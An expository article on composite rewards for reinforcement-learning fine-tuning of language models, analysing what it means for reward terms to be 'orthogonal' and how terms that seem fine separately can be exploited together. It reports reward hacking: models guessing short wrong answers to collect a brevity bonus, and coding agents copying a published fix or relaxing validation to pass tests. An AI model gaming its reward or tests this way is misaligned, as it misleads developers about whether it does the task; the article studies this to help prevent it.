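# Orthogonality of reward terms in composite rewards, and how independent terms can be exploited jointly

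## Composite rewards in fine-tuning

A composite reward is a single score that a developer builds from several narrower scores, called reward terms, to fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning. One term might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it has the required format, and another how long it is. A function called the combining rule turns the terms into the single score, and training maximises only that score.

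In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it acts again, collecting reward along the way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a simpler setup for language models, in which the prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and the reward is usually given once, for the complete response. The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training adjusts the model's weights to increase $J(\pi)$, the average of the scalar reward $R(x,y)$ over prompts and the policy's own responses.

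Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already write, and developers usually want to keep most of what it can do. The model as it stood before this round of training is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The common way to hold training near it is to subtract a penalty for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\,[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over responses drawn from the new policy. Suppose the reference policy produced some response one time in a thousand and the new policy produces it half the time. Each such response then incurs a penalty of $\beta \ln 500$, about $6.2\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.62, so if the response earns a full point more than the alternatives, the change still raises the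 objective. A large enough reward will outweigh the penalty for drift. Some developers leave the penalty out altogether. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), for example, lists no KL term for any of its training runs.

### Where the terms come from

The most trusted reward terms come from verifiers, programs that check a response against something definite, such as a known answer or a set of unit tests. Where no such check exists, developers can train a reward model, a neural network fitted to human comparisons between responses that scores how much people would like a new response. Or they can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model grades one at a time. Developers also use rule-based penalties, mostly for length and malformed output. In one of the Nemotron runs, a response that does no better than the average for its prompt starts to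 lose reward once it passes 32,768 tokens (word pieces), and the deduction rises to 0.25 over the next 16,384.

Developers combine reward terms because a check on the final answer does not measure how the model reached it or how pleasant the response is to read. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and length among the things a developer might want to reward besides correctness. A reward is composite when several terms grade the same response, so a training run can use several sources of reward without having a composite. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for example, describes a stage that trains on verifiers and human-preference rewards together but routes each sample to the verifier or reward model for its task.

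Xiaomi's LLM-Core team describes a current recipe of that kind in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Each update uses 1,568 prompts with 16 responses apiece. For a subset of the coding tasks, those the model already passes often, an agent first studies several old attempts at the task and writes two rubrics. The first covers the resulting code (does it handle edge cases, does it fit the surrounding codebase?), and the second covers the way of working (did the model gather evidence, did it check the effect of its changes?). During training, unit tests give each new attempt a 0 or a 1, a grader scores it on both rubrics, and the reward is the product:

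$$R = R^{\text{test}} \cdot S^{\text{sol}} \cdot S^{\text{beh}}$$

A passing attempt with rubric scores of 0.8 and 0.5 would earn 0.4, while a failing attempt earns 0 whatever its rubric scores. The recipe also penalizes length, but only in successful responses to prompts with a success rate above a threshold, so that the model keeps room to explore on hard problems. For format violations and broken tool calls, the penalty applies to the offending tokens, which get no credit in better-than-average responses and a larger penalty in worse-than-average ones.

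Developers often add reward terms because the single term they started with was going wrong. On the remaining coding tasks, for example, Xiaomi uses a grader that ranks the passing solutions and shifts credit towards the better ones. In audits, policies trained without that grader increasingly suppressed exceptions, relaxed validation and changed configuration to suit the evaluation, all of which help a program pass its tests. Policies trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. It is harder to establish how common elaborate composites are. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though these are often only partly documented.

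### The weighted sum

Products like Xiaomi's are one option. The plainest combining rule, and the one most of the theory assumes, is a weighted sum of $K$ terms:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k R_k(x,y)$$

*Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training agents that search for sources and write cited reports, includes an example with five reward terms ($K = 5$). The rubric score has a weight of 0.70, the citation score has 0.15, and format, number of search calls, and report length have 0.05 each.

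The weights determine how much a gain on one term counts relative to a gain on another. Raising the rubric score from 0.50 to 0.75 adds 0.175 to the total reward. Going from zero to full marks on format, number of search calls and report length together adds 0.15, which is nearly as much and probably much easier. Weights also need not sum to 1. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools, has five weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 1.45.

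Many recipes add reward terms together and attach a condition. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) adds terms for the answer, the format and the use of a browser tool, subtracts a length penalty, and sets the whole reward to zero if the format is invalid. This last rule is a gate, because high scores on the other terms cannot make up for an invalid format. The general form of such rewards is $R = f(R_1, \dots, R_K)$, where $f$ is whatever function the developer chose to combine the terms.

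For the plain sum, a short derivation is worth having at hand. Averages are linear, so for any fixed policy

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{k} w_k J_k(\pi)$$

where $J_k(\pi)$ is the policy's average on term $k$. If the policy is already fixed, measuring the terms separately and measuring the composite come to the same thing. But training changes the policy, and the policy it reaches under the sum may be one that no run on a single term would have reached.

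### A running example, and one step of training

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on mathematics problems with two terms. Correctness pays 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Brevity pays 1 if the response is under 200 tokens and 0 otherwise. The composite, up to a constant factor, is

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{brief}}$$

One prompt asks for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. (The answer is 4, because 46 leaves remainder 4, $4^3 = 64$ leaves remainder 1, and 925 is one more than a multiple of 3.) A model trained on correctness alone answered correctly in 205 tokens. A model trained on the summed reward gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens. Both responses earn the same summed reward, because the wrong one earns the brevity point and the correct one is too long to get it.

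What training does with such rewards depends on the algorithm. The algorithm in most of the recipes above is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so as to tell whether a response did better or worse than usual. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of $n$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the others. The advantage of response $i$ is

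$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

with $\bar r$ the mean reward of the group and $s_r$ its standard deviation. The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantage and lowers that of responses with negative advantage, in proportion to its size.

An invented group of four responses to the remainder problem contains the 205-token solution, the 8-token guess, a correct 150-token solution, and a wrong 400-token one. Their composite rewards are 1, 1, 2 and 0, with a mean of 1, a variance of $(0+0+1+1)/4 = 0.5$, and a standard deviation of 0.71.

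| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Composite reward | Advantage under the composite | Advantage under correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 205 tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong, 8 tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Right, 150 tokens | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1 |

The response that is both correct and short gets the largest advantage, as the designer intended. But the composite does not penalize the 8-token guess, which correctness alone would have penalized as heavily as the rambling failure. It also removes all the credit that the 205-token solution would have received under correctness alone.

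Only differences within the group matter here. Adding 5 to every reward, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is why Xiaomi filters out groups in which every response passes or every response fails. The Nemotron runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* use a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That choice matters for composite rewards because the division also rescales their terms.

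### Reward hacking

The true objective, $R^*$, is what the designer wants, and $J^*(\pi)$ is its average under policy $\pi$. Training does not observe $R^*$ directly. In the running example, the true objective might be the share of problems answered correctly, with length mattering only when two policies are equally accurate. Reward hacking is a change of policy that raises the trained reward while lowering the true objective.

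The formal version comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A trained reward and a true objective form a hackable pair, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$$

A reward and the owner's true values form a hackable pair if they rank two policies in strictly opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any selection of three rooms, and the owner values each room at 1. If the reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, while the owner values these selections at 1 and 2. If the reward counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen, no two selections are ranked in strictly opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable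 despite the omission.

Skalse and colleagues deliberately made their definition cover more than the policy with the highest trained reward. Reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum, and sometimes jumps to a quite different behaviour late in training, so they assume nothing about the path and ask whether any improvement in the trained reward could be a loss in the true objective. This definition is so strict that if the set contains all stochastic policies, almost every interesting pair of rewards is hackable. Hackability also means only that hacking is possible, since training may never go from $\pi$ to $\pi'$.

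In the running example the two policies are easy to find. Let $\pi$ solve 60% of the problems, always in more than 200 tokens; its average composite reward is 0.6. Let $\pi'$ always guess in 8 tokens and be right 10% of the time; its average is $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$. The composite puts the guesser well ahead, and the true objective puts it far behind. (These figures are invented, but Li and colleagues' models did end up guessing when trained on the sum.)

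### Two ways for a term to be fine on its own

The brevity term is separately meaningful, which means that it accurately measures something the designer wants, in this case shorter answers. But if a model is trained on this term alone, every response under 200 tokens gets full marks, right or wrong, and the reward does not favour working the problem out. Li and colleagues note that a run on a secondary term alone may end at nine tokens per response, enough for little more than a guess, while a run on correctness keeps hundreds.

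A second and stronger property is that a term be separately safe: training on it alone does not lower the true objective beyond a stated tolerance. The way to check is a single-term run, which uses one reward term and leaves out the others. Correctness does well on this check. In Li and colleagues' correctness-only runs, the share of held-out problems with at least one right answer in four tries rose from 0.14 to 0.48 for a small Qwen model and from 0.08 to 0.63 for a larger one. Brevity fails it for any model that was solving problems to begin with. (The baseline matters. A model that starts at 0.14 has little to lose by guessing, and there the damage shows up mainly against what correctness training would have achieved.)

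A reward term can be meaningful without being safe, or the reverse. Brevity is meaningful but unsafe. A term that gives every response the same reward is safe, because all its advantages are zero under GRPO, but it measures nothing. Verifiers can also be unsafe. *MiMo-V2.6* describes coding agents that passed the unit tests by downloading a newer release of the software and copying the published fix. The tests correctly confirmed that the patch worked, but they didn't measure whether the model had learned to repair anything.

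"Each of these rewards is fine" can mean that each term is meaningful or that each is safe to train on. The collapse into guessing shows that separately meaningful terms can add up to a composite that is unsafe to train on. It leaves open whether separately safe terms can do the same, because training on brevity alone would have exposed the problem in advance. The harder case is a joint exploit, which is reward hacking under the composite that tests of the individual terms did not reveal. Developers who call their terms orthogonal usually mean to rule this case out.

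## What it means for reward terms to be orthogonal

In geometry, two vectors are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, or equivalently if their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is zero. People who build composite rewards use the word for at least six different conditions. Two terms might be uncorrelated across the responses a model writes, or they might be statistically independent, which is stronger. Their score vectors or their training gradients might be perpendicular. The terms might score different parts of the response. Or the designer might value each term regardless of how the response scores on the other. A pair of terms can meet one of these conditions and fail most of the others, and only some of the conditions affect what training does.

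### Covariance and independence

Fix a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, and write $\mu_k$ for the average of term $k$ over the policy's responses to that prompt. The covariance of two terms is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(R_1,R_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R_1-\mu_1)(R_2-\mu_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}[R_1R_2]-\mu_1\mu_2$$

Terms are orthogonal in the first sense if this is zero. The condition depends on the policy as well as on the terms. Take the four invented responses to the remainder problem: the long correct solution, the 8-token guess, the short correct solution and the long wrong one. If they are equally likely, correctness and brevity each average 0.5, a quarter of responses earn both, and the covariance is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. Now suppose the model writes the long solution half the time, guesses 30% of the time, and produces the other two 10% of the time each. Correctness averages 0.6, brevity averages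 0.4, and only 10% of responses earn both, so the covariance is $0.1 - 0.24 = -0.14$. The terms are the same as before. (The equal-probability case is also the group in which the summed reward failed to penalize the guess, so zero covariance offers no protection against that.)

Statistical independence is the second sense. It requires

$$P(R_1=a,\,R_2=b \mid x) = P(R_1=a \mid x)\,P(R_2=b \mid x)$$

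for every pair of values $a$ and $b$, so that knowing one score tells you nothing about the other. Independence implies zero covariance. The converse holds when each term takes only two values, as correctness and brevity do, because then the two averages and the covariance fix the whole joint distribution. With three or more terms, checking pairs is not enough. Let two terms each pay 1 half the time, independently, and let a third pay 1 when exactly one of the first two does. Every pair is independent, yet any two scores determine the remaining one.

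Some reward terms cannot be independent under any policy worth training. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) rewards code for having valid syntax, compiling, running without errors and passing every test, and each of these requires the one before. If 80% of programs run and 30% pass, the covariance of running and passing is $0.3 - 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, and no policy can make it negative. In other cases, developers create the dependence when they design the reward. In the tool-calling experiments in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026), the format, length and structure terms drop to zero whenever the accuracy term is not positive, so all four tend to rise and fall together.

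### How covariance enters a training step

Covariance matters for training because, in a simplified model, it equals the side effect that a small step on one term has on the other. The simplified model is a tabular softmax policy, which gives each possible response $y$ its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit, and sets $\pi(y) = e^{\theta_y}/\sum_{y'} e^{\theta_{y'}}$. Differentiating the average of term $k$ gives

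$$\frac{\partial J_k}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big[R_k(y)-\mu_k\big], \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla J_k = F R_k \quad\text{with}\quad F=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$$

Here $R_k$ is the list of the term's scores on all responses. The matrix $F$ is also the Fisher information matrix, which measures how far a small change in the logits moves the distribution over responses. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the ordinary gradient by $F^\dagger$, the pseudoinverse of $F$. ($F$ has no ordinary inverse because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the policy.) *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for this kind of policy and without a KL penalty, the natural gradient is the list of rewards minus its unweighted average over all responses.

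Now take the inner product of two natural gradients, using $F$ to measure lengths and angles:

$$(F^\dagger \nabla J_1)^\top F\, (F^\dagger \nabla J_2) = R_1^\top F R_2 = \sum_y \pi(y) R_1(y)R_2(y) - \mu_1\mu_2 = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(R_1,R_2)$$

The middle step uses $\nabla J_k = FR_k$ and $FF^\dagger F = F$. So two terms have orthogonal natural gradients exactly when their covariance is zero. The same quantity gives the side effect. A natural-gradient step of size $\eta$ on $R_1$ alone changes the average of $R_2$ by

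$$\Delta J_2 = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(R_1,R_2) + O(\eta^2)$$

The covariance in the remainder problem is −0.14, so a step of 0.1 on brevity should lower accuracy from 0.6 to about 0.586. An exact calculation gives 0.5859. If the covariance were zero, accuracy would stay at 0.6 to first order.

The ordinary gradient weights the responses differently. Its inner product is

$$\nabla J_1 \cdot \nabla J_2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big[R_1(y)-\mu_1\big]\big[R_2(y)-\mu_2\big]$$

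with the probability squared, so common responses count for much more. Even independent terms can fail this test. Let a model be correct 80% of the time and brief 80% of the time, independently, with one response for each of the four combinations, so that their probabilities are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The covariance is zero, but the sum above comes to 0.0092. An ordinary gradient step on correctness therefore makes the model slightly briefer too, mostly because it pushes hardest on the response that is already the most common, and that response happens to be short.

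Orthogonal policy gradients are a separate sense for this reason, and for a real network the gap from covariance is wider. A language model does not have one logit per response. Its responses share billions of weights, and the inner product of the two gradients becomes

$$\nabla J_1\cdot\nabla J_2 = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(R_1(y)-\mu_1\big)\big(R_2(y')-\mu_2\big)\;\nabla\log\pi(y)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y')\Big]$$

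for $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the policy. The last factor is large when the weight changes that make $y$ more likely also make $y'$ more likely. If the responses that score well on correctness resemble, from the network's side, the ones that score well on brevity, then training on either will promote both, whatever their covariance.

Some evidence on how well this identity holds in practice comes from the special case of *entropy*, which measures how spread out a policy's responses are. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives that a natural-gradient step changes entropy by roughly $-\eta$ times the covariance between a response's log-probability and its advantage. This is the same identity, with log-probability as the second term. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared such covariances with the entropy changes in actual GRPO runs and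 found only weak correlations. It suggests the reason may be that the derivations assume a simpler optimiser than the one used in training. A measured covariance is therefore only a rough guide to what happens in a real run.

### Zero covariance is weaker than independence

Suppose that $R_1$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that $R_2 = R_1^2$. For example, $R_1$ might score which side a reply takes in a dispute (against, neutral, for), and $R_2$ might reward taking either side. $R_1$ completely determines $R_2$, yet their covariance is $\mathbb{E}[R_1^3] - \mathbb{E}[R_1]\,\mathbb{E}[R_1^2] = 0$.

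Natural-gradient steps on $R_1$ add a multiple of $R_1(y)$ to each logit, so after a total step of $\eta$ the new policy is proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{\eta R_1(y)}$. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that this is the classical multiplicative-weights update, in which each option's probability grows exponentially with its payoff. The KL-regularised optimum has the same form: it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Training on $R_1$ alone with $\beta = 0.5$ would therefore end at $\eta = 2$ in this table:

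| Total step $\eta$ | Average of $R_1$ | Average of $R_2$ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The first small training step barely changes $R_2$, as the identity implies. Full training raises it from 0.67 to 0.88 because training towards "for" removes neutral replies and leaves those that take a side.

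The covariance itself moves as the policy moves. Differentiating twice along the path gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[R_2] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(R_1,R_2), \qquad \frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\eta(R_1,R_2) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[(R_1-\mu_1)^2(R_2-\mu_2)\big]$$

where the averages on the right are under the policy at that point. The last expression is a third cross-moment. It starts at $2/3 - 4/9 = 2/9$ in the example, so terms that begin uncorrelated become correlated straight away. The effect also runs in only one direction here. Training on $R_2$ boosts −1 and 1 equally, and the average of $R_1$ stays at zero however long the training lasts. Covariance is symmetric between the terms, so it cannot reveal this difference.

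If the two terms had been independent, reweighting by $e^{\eta R_1}$ would have left the distribution of $R_2$ unchanged for every $\eta$. This is why the guarantees for composite rewards rely on independence.

### Orthogonal as reward functions

Another approach is to treat each term as a vector, with one entry for every prompt-response pair, and check whether the vectors are perpendicular. The raw inner product is useless for this because it can change when training does not. Over the four remainder responses, correctness is $(1,0,1,0)$ and brevity is $(0,1,1,0)$, so their inner product is 1. Adding 5 to every brevity reward would raise the inner product to 11 but leave training exactly the same. We therefore have to remove differences that cannot affect behaviour before comparing the vectors.

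*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compares two rewards using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). In tasks with many steps, a designer can add certain bonuses for moving between states, known as potential shaping, without changing which policies are best. EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form that these bonuses don't affect. It then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, $1/\sqrt2$ (about 0.71) for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite rewards.

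STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose, use a stricter standardisation. One version replaces the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ is the next state, $V^\pi$ is the total reward to expect from a state onwards, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. In fine-tuning nothing follows the response, so the last term vanishes, and $V^\pi(x)$ is just the average reward for the prompt:

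$$c(R)(x,y) = R(x,y) - \mu(x)$$

If nothing follows the response, EPIC's formula also reduces to subtracting an average for the prompt. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes standardising geometrically, as a linear map that flattens the irrelevant dimensions and leaves $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions when there are $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. One prompt with four responses keeps three dimensions, because standardising removes only the common offset. After standardising, the correctness vector is $(0.5,-0.5,0.5,-0.5)$ and the brevity vector is $(-0.5,0.5,0.5,-0.5)$, so their inner product is 0.

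That calculation counted all four responses equally. The general version needs a weighting $D$, which Gleave and colleagues call a coverage distribution, and the third sense of orthogonality is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[c(R_1)(x,y)\;c(R_2)(x,y)\big] = 0$$

If $D$ consists of the training prompts and the policy's own responses, and $c$ subtracts the policy's own average, the left-hand side is the average within-prompt covariance. A different $D$ can give a different answer for the same terms. If $D$ weighted every possible string equally, the answer would depend almost entirely on gibberish. Gleave and colleagues recommend a $D$ that broadly covers plausible behaviour, and their guarantee weakens as the trained policies put more probability on behaviour that $D$ hardly covers. They and Skalse's group designed these distances to certify that a learned reward is close to the true one,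 and neither guarantee covers training on the sum of two orthogonal rewards.

The distance estimates in the STARC experiments ranked rewards in the expected order but were too noisy to establish orthogonality. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues expected a randomly generated reward to be orthogonal to the true one. They estimated the distance between the two as 1.38, close to the $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ that separates perpendicular vectors of length 1. But the same procedure gave an estimate of 0.90 for two rewards whose real distance is 0.

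### Within one prompt and across prompts

So far each covariance has belonged to a single prompt. Developers often compute correlations over a whole batch of prompts instead, and the law of total covariance splits the result into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R_1,R_2) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(R_1,R_2\mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mu_1(x),\,\mu_2(x)\big)$$

The first part is the average within-prompt covariance. The second measures whether prompts that score high on one term also score high on the other. They can have opposite signs. Here are invented counts for ten responses to an easy problem and ten to a hard one:

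| | Correct, short | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hard problem | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

On the easy problem, 80% of the responses are correct, 80% are short, and 60% are both, so the covariance is $0.60 - 0.64 = -0.04$. On the hard problem, 20% are correct, 20% are short, and none are both, so the covariance is $0 - 0.04 = -0.04$. The pooled covariance is $+0.05$, because both averages fall from 0.8 on the easy problem to 0.2 on the hard one, which contributes $+0.09$. If a policy kept only its short responses, its accuracy would fall from 0.8 to 0.75 on the easy problem and from 0.2 to 0 on the hard one, yet a developer who looked only at the pooled covariance would conclude that short answers tend to be correct.

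GRPO responds to the within-prompt part of the covariance, because subtracting the group mean removes whatever a prompt adds equally to all its responses. Hu and colleagues observe that the within-prompt covariances also affect the denominator, since the variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms. Averaging over prompts can also mislead. If the covariance is $+0.04$ on half the prompts and $-0.04$ on the other half, the average is zero even though the terms are not orthogonal on any prompt.

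Pooled measures are still common. Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, define the "alignment" of reward terms as the sum of their weighted pairwise covariances, over prompts and responses together, divided by the variance of the composite. They describe it as running from −1 to 1, with values near 1 for terms that improve together, but two identical terms with equal weights score only 1/4, the most any two terms can reach, and terms that nearly cancel can score far below −1. Olaleye and colleagues measured correlations over whole batches and found that the cross-terms accounted for 34% of the variance of the summed signal with two reward terms, 49% with three and 57% with four. They caution that these figures would not apply to a method that normalises each term within its prompt's group, and that they did not record the within-group version.

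The relationship between brevity and correctness has been measured both across questions and among responses to the same question. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports strong negative correlations between length and accuracy across questions, and raises the question of whether long answers cause errors or hard questions cause both. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compares responses to the same question, using ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two distilled reasoning models and dropping the problems on which all ten were right or all ten wrong. On the remaining problems, shorter responses were more often correct, and wrong responses were longer than right ones by 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger.

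Li and colleagues' models were trained on correctness plus brevity, a term that might seem harmless or even helpful, and ended up guessing in a handful of tokens. Covariance weights responses by how often the policy currently writes them, and a model that reasons for thousands of tokens almost never writes an eight-token guess. The reward for such guesses therefore barely affects the measured covariance until training has made them common.

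### Terms that read different parts of the response

Designers sometimes separate reward terms by computing each from a different part of the response. *ReasonXL* (2026) trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French. Its accuracy term depends only on the final boxed answer. Its language term runs a language detector on the reasoning and on the remaining text, excluding the boxed answer, and weights the two scores 0.6 and 0.4. If a response consists of parts $y_A$ and $y_B$, the terms have the form $R_1 = f(x, y_A)$ and $R_2 = g(x, y_B)$.

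This is a fact about the scoring programs that can be verified by reading their code. It ensures that editing the boxed answer cannot change the language score. But the same model writes both parts, and its answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model reasons in Italian half the time and in English half the time, and is right in 40% of the Italian cases and 60% of the English ones. The covariance of the Italian and accuracy terms is $0.20 - 0.25 = -0.05$. Rewarding only Italian until the model always reasons in it would lower accuracy from 50% to 40%, even though the language detector does not take the answer as input.

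Scoring separate parts of the output, $y_A$ and $y_B$, makes two reward terms independent only if the policy generates those parts independently given the prompt $x$, so that $\pi(y_A, y_B \mid x) = \pi(y_A \mid x)\,\pi(y_B \mid x)$. Chain-of-thought training instead aims for an answer that depends on the reasoning.

### Additive independence of the designer's values

The remaining sense is about what the designer wants, and no statistic of the model's responses can settle it. It comes from decision theory. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, asked when the value of an outcome with several attributes is a sum of separate values, one per attribute. His answer uses gambles. For correctness and brevity, imagine two policies:

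- The first gives a correct short answer half the time and a wrong long answer half the time.
- The second gives a correct long answer half the time and a wrong short answer half the time.

Each policy is correct half the time and short half the time. They differ only in which qualities occur together. The designer's values are additively independent if the designer is indifferent between them. Writing $u(c,b)$ for the value of a response with correctness $c$ and brevity $b$, indifference means

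$$u(1,1)+u(0,0) = u(1,0)+u(0,1)$$

and rearranging gives $u(1,1) = u(1,0) + [\,u(0,1)-u(0,0)\,]$, so brevity adds the same amount to a correct answer as to a wrong one. Fishburn proved the general result for any number of attributes. Keeney and Raiffa later made the condition, under the name of additive independence, part of the standard toolkit for eliciting preferences.

Suppose one policy gives short correct answers half the time and long wrong answers the other half, while a second gives long correct answers half the time and short wrong answers the other half. Most people who want short answers would prefer the first policy. If a long correct answer is worth 1, a short correct answer 1.2, and a wrong answer 0 at any length, the first policy is worth 0.6 on average and the second 0.5. But a reward that adds 1 for correctness and 1 for brevity gives both policies an average score of 1.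 Changing the weights can't fix this, because both policies are correct half the time and short half the time, so any weighted sum of the two terms scores them equally.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a tool-using agent, describes running into this problem. Its first reward added a grounding term to correctness and subtracted penalties for cost, redundancy and actions, and every term counted whether or not the answer was correct. The account calls this "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one". It shaped better behaviour than correctness alone, but the model then exploited it.

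Weaker assumptions about values allow other combining rules. In *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, Fishburn and Keeney (1975) derive additive, multiplicative and quasi-additive forms, the last two of which allow interactions between attributes. They also show that if utility has no upper or lower bound, the additive form must hold unless preferences over some attributes reverse. Reward terms usually range from 0 to 1, so a designer cannot use that result to justify a sum.

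### Which sense implies which

The table gives each condition for two terms. The implications in the first four rows hold for one prompt at a time, unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Sense | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero covariance | $\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(R_1,R_2\mid x)=0$ | Orthogonal natural gradients for a tabular softmax policy. Independence only if both terms are two-valued |
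| Independence | Joint distribution equals the product of the separate ones | Zero covariance. Ordinary gradients may still overlap |
| Orthogonal reward functions | $\mathbb{E}_D[c(R_1)\,c(R_2)]=0$ | Zero within-prompt covariance on average over prompts, if $D$ and $c$ use the policy's own responses |
| Orthogonal policy gradients | $\nabla J_1\cdot\nabla J_2=0$ | A small gradient step on one term leaves the other's average unchanged to first order |
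| Disjoint reading | $R_1=f(x,y_A)$, $R_2=g(x,y_B)$ | Independence, if the policy also writes the two parts independently |
| Additive independence | $u(1,1)+u(0,0)=u(1,0)+u(0,1)$ | Some sum of separate values matches the designer's. Nothing about the policy |

The last two rows are about the scoring code and the designer, so training doesn't change them. The conditions in the other rows can hold at the start of a run and fail by the end.

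### A paper that calls its terms orthogonal

*Constraint Decomposition for Multi-Objective Instruction-Following in Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) splits the reward for following instructions into four "orthogonal components": semantic correctness, structural organisation, format, and meta-level requirements such as safety and tone. Three annotators compared pairs of responses on each aspect. A single 7-billion-parameter encoder turns the prompt and response into a vector $h$, and four small heads compute the scores as $R_i = W_i^\top h + b_i$.

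The paper uses the word in more than one sense. Its four categories are separate in meaning. The paper also claims that the heads produce "uncorrelated signals", which is the first sense, zero covariance, and cites its ablation studies as validation. Those studies report a correlation between heads of 0.35 with four heads, 0.48 with two and 0.58 with six. Four heads are the least correlated of the versions tested, but 0.35 is not close to zero, and the paper does not say whether the figure is within prompts or pooled over them. The architecture gives no reason to expect zero either. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of $h$, the covariance of two heads is $W_i^\top C\, W_j$, so even perpendicular weight vectors would usually give correlated scores.

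Then there is the claim that each component "provides an independent gradient", which sounds like the fourth sense. In support, Paunova reports a correlation of 0.76 between gradients and the constraints that a response violated, against 0.34 for a single reward model. That is evidence that the training signal points at the right failure. It does not measure the angle between one term's gradient and another's. The combining rule also ties the terms together. Leaving aside a penalty of −5 for responses that fail the safety threshold, the reward is

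$$R = (w_{\text{sem}}R_{\text{sem}} + w_{\text{struct}}R_{\text{struct}})\,(0.8 + 0.2\,w_{\text{fmt}}R_{\text{fmt}})$$

and here the payoff for better formatting is proportional to the score for content. This is a sensible choice for a designer who cares less about the format of a bad answer. It amounts to denying that the values are additively independent, and the paper does report that a linear combination performed worse.

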